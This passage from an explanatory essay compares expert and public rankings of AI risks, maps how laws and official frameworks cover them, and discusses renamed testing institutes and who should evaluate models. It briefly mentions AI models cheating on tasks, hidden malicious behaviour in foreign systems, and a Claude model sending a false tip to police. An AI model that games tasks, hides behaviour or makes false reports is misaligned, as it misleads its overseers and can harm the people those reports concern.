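Fairness has its own column, but the rating depends heavily on which column an expert has in mind. One expert thought it would be hard to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. Over five years, that would total $100 billion, a catastrophic financial loss, although the same events might count only as "substantial" discrimination. A single loss of $20 billion doesn't match any level, because the financial column jumps from $10 billion to $100 billion.

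The levels are also hard to compare across columns. A data breach affecting two million people and an accident that kills half a million are both "severe". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they rated alongside a million deaths, might be closer to 100 million deaths.

The threshold for "substantial" is low, at $1 million. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes an expert who imagined 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000, losing a year's work to AI. Their combined loss would be $10 million, ten times the threshold. The low threshold may help explain why average scores cluster around 3.

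### Why overreliance came both eighth and twentieth

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%), deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts had no consensus about what to worry about most. Two of the top five involve false or manipulative content, which is further evidence that misinformation remains a leading concern.

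Overreliance ranked eighth by this measure, twelve places higher than by severity, possibly because different people answered. Only the 111 experts who said they knew about overreliance could rate its severity, whereas everyone could choose it as a concern, and people from other fields may have been reacting to its prominence.

The severity scale is another likely reason. The study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, but the scale has no separate column for these harms, so an expert could think them widespread and important and have nowhere to record them. Saeri and colleagues mention both explanations without choosing between them. Their data are public, so someone could check whether the 111 specialists chose overreliance as a concern less often than the others did.

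### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts judged people who use AI systems, and people who don't use them but are affected by their decisions, to be the most vulnerable. Both groups had median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with medians of 4 or 5 for most risks.

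A rejected job applicant is among the most exposed to harm but has little responsibility for preventing it. Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation, where passengers face the danger and manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Aviation has mandatory standards and liability rules to enforce this, but comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

Experts agreed most about the extremes. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and most chose the median itself. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

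In the written comments, experts also disagreed about questions that more data would not settle, such as who is responsible for discrimination. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that the model's users should bear more responsibility than its maker. Another wanted to hold cloud companies highly responsible, because developers often switch on a cloud service's built-in bias detection and trust it to work.

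The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough. Its main argument is that a developer who slows down to improve safety bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. This economic argument is reasonable, but the ratings don't test it because nobody asked the experts which measures would work.

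### How much weight the probabilities can bear

The probabilities are averages of expert beliefs, and nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues cite research comparing specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities. They know more about the subject, but they may be worse at estimating probabilities.

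The panel may also be skewed towards people who worry about AI risks, since they are more likely to study those risks and to answer a long survey about them. Some members volunteered through a public form, and only 163 of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues took part. Members from Europe and North America made up 79% of the panel, and only nine members worked for leading AI companies.

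The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate a combined probability and warn against inferring a high one. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but they overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one disaster could follow from several risks at once.

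The figures are even harder to interpret because they lack a baseline. In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. Cybercrime, for instance, already causes more than $10 billion of damage a year, which is why the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss to $100 billion. An expert who expects cybercrime to pass that threshold might attribute all the damage to AI, or only the part that would not have happened without AI.

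For these reasons, the study is a weak basis for the claim by Saeri and colleagues that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks. The frameworks they cite include guidelines for dams, where engineers can inspect the structure and study earlier failures. The study better supports treating the top five as a group that deserves attention, though even that judgement dates from 2025, before events such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

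### What the public notices and misses

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 people in the US short stories about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 stories, two for each of 12 ways generative AI can fail, and based many of them on real incidents. Eight experts checked what each one illustrated.

Each participant saw one scenario. Half read only about the use, such as asking Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and suggested what might go wrong. The other half also read about the failure, in this case a recipe containing nuts, and rated how likely it was. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

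People asked to suggest a failure mostly described ones they could see in the chatbot's answers. Poor or unsatisfactory output appeared in 27.8% of their responses and hallucination in 26.7%. Few mentioned malicious use, developers' collection of data without consent, or a lack of transparency about what a model can do. Yet malicious use and problematic data collection were the two most common failures in the 499 incidents Li and colleagues had studied earlier. Misinformation is therefore a prominent concern for the public too, mainly in the form of wrong answers users receive themselves.

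People may still be aware of the other failures. Participants were asked to describe something that could go wrong, so a person who wrote about hallucination may have known about data collection too. The participant was also the user in most scenarios, and few people imagine themselves deliberately using AI to cause harm.

The context strongly affected which harms people thought of. Two scenarios illustrated the same failure of common sense, but people worried about false beliefs and loss of trust when Waso wrongly said that no African country begins with K, and about injury when it put nuts in the recipe. Before they saw any scenario, people had mostly mentioned effects on society, such as job losses (12.8%), or on the environment (11.6%), and 42.9% had said only positive things about AI's impact.

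People generally thought the failures and harms in the scenarios were likely. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier survey in which participants considered most AI risks unlikely, and suggest that a realistic story makes a risk easier to believe. If so, how worried the public appears can depend on a survey's wording.

The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. About 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a 2025 Pew survey. People who didn't use generative AI raised problematic data collection as a concern more often, so a more typical sample might have raised it more.

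The public and the experts gave similar answers about who should address the harms. Among the public, 48.9% named governments and regulators, 46.7% named AI companies, and only 11.6% named users. Many of those who named users wanted them to check chatbots' answers. Checking helps when an answer is wrong, but users can't tell from an answer whose data the developer collected, and a rejected job applicant may never see the system's output.

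## How the categories enter law and official frameworks

When a government writes a concern into law or assigns it to a public testing body, it shows that it is prepared to act on that concern, or at least wants to appear so. Legal texts are therefore good evidence of official priorities, but not of how serious a risk is.

### What 1,000 documents cover

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced a joint project with the MIT AI Risk Initiative that sorts more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and similar documents by the risks they cover. The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of texts that directly address AI. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores each document on the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, and 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures. To score 3, a document must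 include measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. The researchers chose Claude after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET.

The documents most often cover attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. They least often cover AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power, and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the most covered risks may fit existing legal concepts better.

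*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for 684 US federal documents from the archive, covering January 2020 to January 2026. The last column of this table shows how many of the published risk frameworks reviewed by Slattery and colleagues mention the same risk.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Published frameworks |
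|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 | 34% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 | 56% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 | 56% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (24%) | 72 | 30% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 (19%) | 50 | 51% |
| False information | 91 (13%) | 25 | 37% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 | 63% |
| Overreliance | 82 (12%) | 24 | 33% |
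| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 | 41% |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 | 3% |

Security is mentioned most often, but nearly as many documents contain detailed measures on transparency. Discrimination is the most common risk in the published frameworks, yet only about one in eight federal documents mentions it. The gap is widest for concentration of power. Experts in the Delphi study put it among the five most severe risks, but only one document sets out measures against it.

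A low count doesn't prove that lawmakers have neglected a category, because AGORA leaves out general laws. Employment law already forbids discrimination in résumé screening, whether or not the law mentions AI, and the claims against Workday rest on such laws. The count also includes proposals that never became law, and it gives a major executive order the same weight as a bill on flood research that lists machine learning as a possible topic.

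The model also tends to overstate coverage, finding it wherever a document uses the language of governance. An older version of the map, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned against concluding that governance failure was among the most covered risks, because language models misunderstood the category. The table therefore omits governance failure, although Hung and colleagues count 267 documents that mention it. Most of the archive is American. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, based on data from 23 March 2026, says that a systematic check of the classifications is still under way.

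Counting the documents that mention a sector can miss oversight that already exists, as in banking. Experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad area of risk mention the sector. Banks, however, have long had their own rules and inspectors. A framework for bank examiners from the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, has headings for privacy, cybersecurity, testing, independent challenge and transparency (OCC, 2026). No heading is called fairness, though an examiner could look for discriminatory lending under "compliance".

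In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller set of 21 laws and frameworks. Franklin alone scored each one on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and economic and social risks scored close to zero.

### The UK institute drops bias

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", but he didn't mention misinformation in the letter.

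Kyle argued that the new name better described the institute's work on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The capabilities most relevant to national security had grown over the previous 18 months. He also thought the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but cited no survey. Other parts of the department would deal with bias, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination.

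Critics doubted that anyone would take over the work the institute had dropped. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through its own institute and had no clear plan for tackling them otherwise.

The Center for AI Policy's fear that the institute would neglect malfunctions has proved largely unfounded. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the institute's later work on cheating concerns models that nobody has attacked.

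Birtwistle's objection has held up better. Supporting new ways to reduce bias is different from testing the systems people already use. The police face search shows that other UK bodies can run such tests, but also that a regulator may not hear about a known problem for more than a year. Moving a concern to other bodies works only if one of them is required to look for the problem and tell the rest.

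### The US edits its framework

In America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its risk management framework, and presented the change as a defence of free speech. The UK government also moved away from bias, but it dropped free speech as a subject instead of citing it as a reason for the change.

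In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revision among future work in a presentation to its advisers. It was still unfinished in August, when the web version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress". Slow progress was common, and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by 27 August the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54.

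The instruction does not require NIST to drop fairness, which is one of the framework's seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It would affect passages such as the recommendation that organisations prioritise diversity in the teams that manage AI risks. An evaluator could still test a résumé screener for bias under the revised text, but would have less official guidance on why or how.

NIST also still works on false content. The same plan calls for NIST to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to consider turning its deepfake tests into a formal guideline for forensic examiners. A chatbot that repeats a foreign government's falsehoods is now a security concern, but that description doesn't cover one that invents a drug dose, even though it may do a patient more harm.

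### New names for the testing bodies

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, had already announced the US AI Safety Institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Lutnick said national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Carvao (2025) found this somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also promised that the centre would uphold national security standards.

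By November 2026 the centre had a third name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's evaluations of national security threats focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The centre also has to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. Its remit doesn't mention fairness, though NIST's Information Technology Laboratory still works on measuring trustworthiness.

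The international network of these bodies also dropped "safety" from its name. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name describes the members' work but doesn't specify which harms they look for.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use and general-purpose models according to capability. Software that screens job applicants is "high-risk", so its maker must examine the training data for bias, document the system, protect it against attack, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The Act specifically requires that this person be able to stay aware of automation bias. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

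The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, developers must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due to start that day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Governance Handbook*, dates the resulting change to the Act, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus,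 to May 2026. Greco (2026), in *Beyond rules and tools*, calls Europe's change of course a "quiet retreat". The delay also had a practical reason, as the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

US state laws on frontier developers are much narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual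 independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

California's law covers only catastrophic risk, so it doesn't apply to a biased résumé screener. It sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Delphi study set the threshold at more than a million deaths. A risk that is catastrophic under California's law could therefore rank as only "substantial" or "severe" on the study's scale.

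This table shows how the five categories appear in these laws.

| Category | Legal duty | Evidence demanded | Who judges it | Accepted test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | EU: look for harmful bias in the data of high-risk systems and reduce it | Records of the data and the checks | Usually the maker; national authorities can inspect | No. The Act sets no measure and no maximum gap |
| Security | EU: protect high-risk systems and the most capable models against attack | Test results, including adversarial tests of the most capable models | The maker; for models, also the Commission's AI Office | In part. Methods exist, but no general pass mark |
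| Safety | EU: assess and reduce systemic risks. California and New York: publish a safety framework. Illinois: have an annual audit | Risk assessments, frameworks, incident reports, audit reports | The developer, then the AI Office, state officials or an auditor | No agreed level of tolerable risk |
| Transparency | EU: document systems and models, and explain some decisions. California: publish a report with each new frontier model | The documents and explanations | Regulators, and anyone who reads the published documents | Yes for whether a document exists, no for whether an explanation is true |
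| Trust | EU: help overseers of high-risk systems to avoid relying on them too much | Instructions and a description of the oversight | The maker, then the organisation using the system | No, though reliance experiments could supply one |

### Duties without a test

The easiest duties to enforce concern paperwork and deadlines. It is much easier for an official to check whether a company has published a framework or reported an incident within 72 hours than to check whether the framework makes anyone safer.

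Fairness measures usually conflict, and the AI Act doesn't specify which one matters most. The maker of a résumé screener could report whichever measure its product does well on. A technical standard could prevent this by setting a measure for each use, but that would settle an ethical question in a technical document.

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. In some areas those protocols barely exist. NIST is still collecting comments on its draft guidance for uplift studies, and its guidelines on automated evaluations were also a draft in March 2026. Developers can meet the duty with either a serious study or a weak one, because regulators have little basis for judging the quality of either.

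A developer's compliance with an incident-reporting rule is clear only once someone has decided what counts as an incident. California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which by the state's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for about two months, but the time before discovery doesn't count towards the limit. A false tip that ended up as spam would also almost certainly not qualify as a critical safety incident.

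### Who should do the testing

Under the AI Act, the maker of a hiring system normally assesses its own product. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of the most capable ones to use independent evaluators in many cases. California requires developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments but doesn't require outside involvement.

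One argument for independent evaluators is that a developer gains from a lenient result. Another is that outsiders can catch honest mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies the second argument to the US government. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a secret test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can spot an error. The government asks developers of the models that meet the standard for access up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", a status with no published criteria.

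The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and take no money from the developers. Using them would answer the objection that publishing the test would help attackers and let developers train for it. The centres would not be fully independent, however, because they depend on contracts from the agencies whose standards they would be checking.

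Supporters of voluntary testing can point to CAISI's agreements with developers, which give it access to models before release and permission to attack them. CAISI shares the results confidentially so that developers can improve their safeguards. A company may show more to a partner than to an inspector who can fine it. Voluntary methods can also change within weeks, whereas a test written into law might stay in force after it stops being useful. That is a serious argument against writing a benchmark into law, because many current benchmarks measure something other than what they are labeled as measuring.

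Outsiders have to take the test results on trust. On 3 August 2026, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Without these details, a buyer can't tell what a model that "passed" was able to resist, or whether it could have failed. CAISI publishes some evaluations, including several of Chinese models, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use them when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

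Keeping the questions in a hacking test secret may be justified, but it is harder to justify withholding the evaluator's name, the kind of attacker, the number of attempts and the rule for passing, because none of these would help an attacker much.

Accreditation, in which an authority checks that a testing body is competent and impartial, would make outside results easier to trust. It already exists for some of this work. Abdullahi notes that a new international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, allows third parties to certify an organisation's AI management system. The certificate covers how a company manages its risks, and a company that does this well can still release a model that leaks files.

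Accrediting someone to judge the model itself is realistic where the right answers are known. The National Physical Laboratory could count false matches because it knew who was in every photograph. No auditor has a comparable set of known answers for testing whether a model would help a beginner make a virus. The Illinois auditors could still check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported them accurately and applied the safeguards in its own framework. It is up to legislators to decide whether that framework accepts too much risk, but SB 315's audits begin in 2028 even if they have not decided by then.
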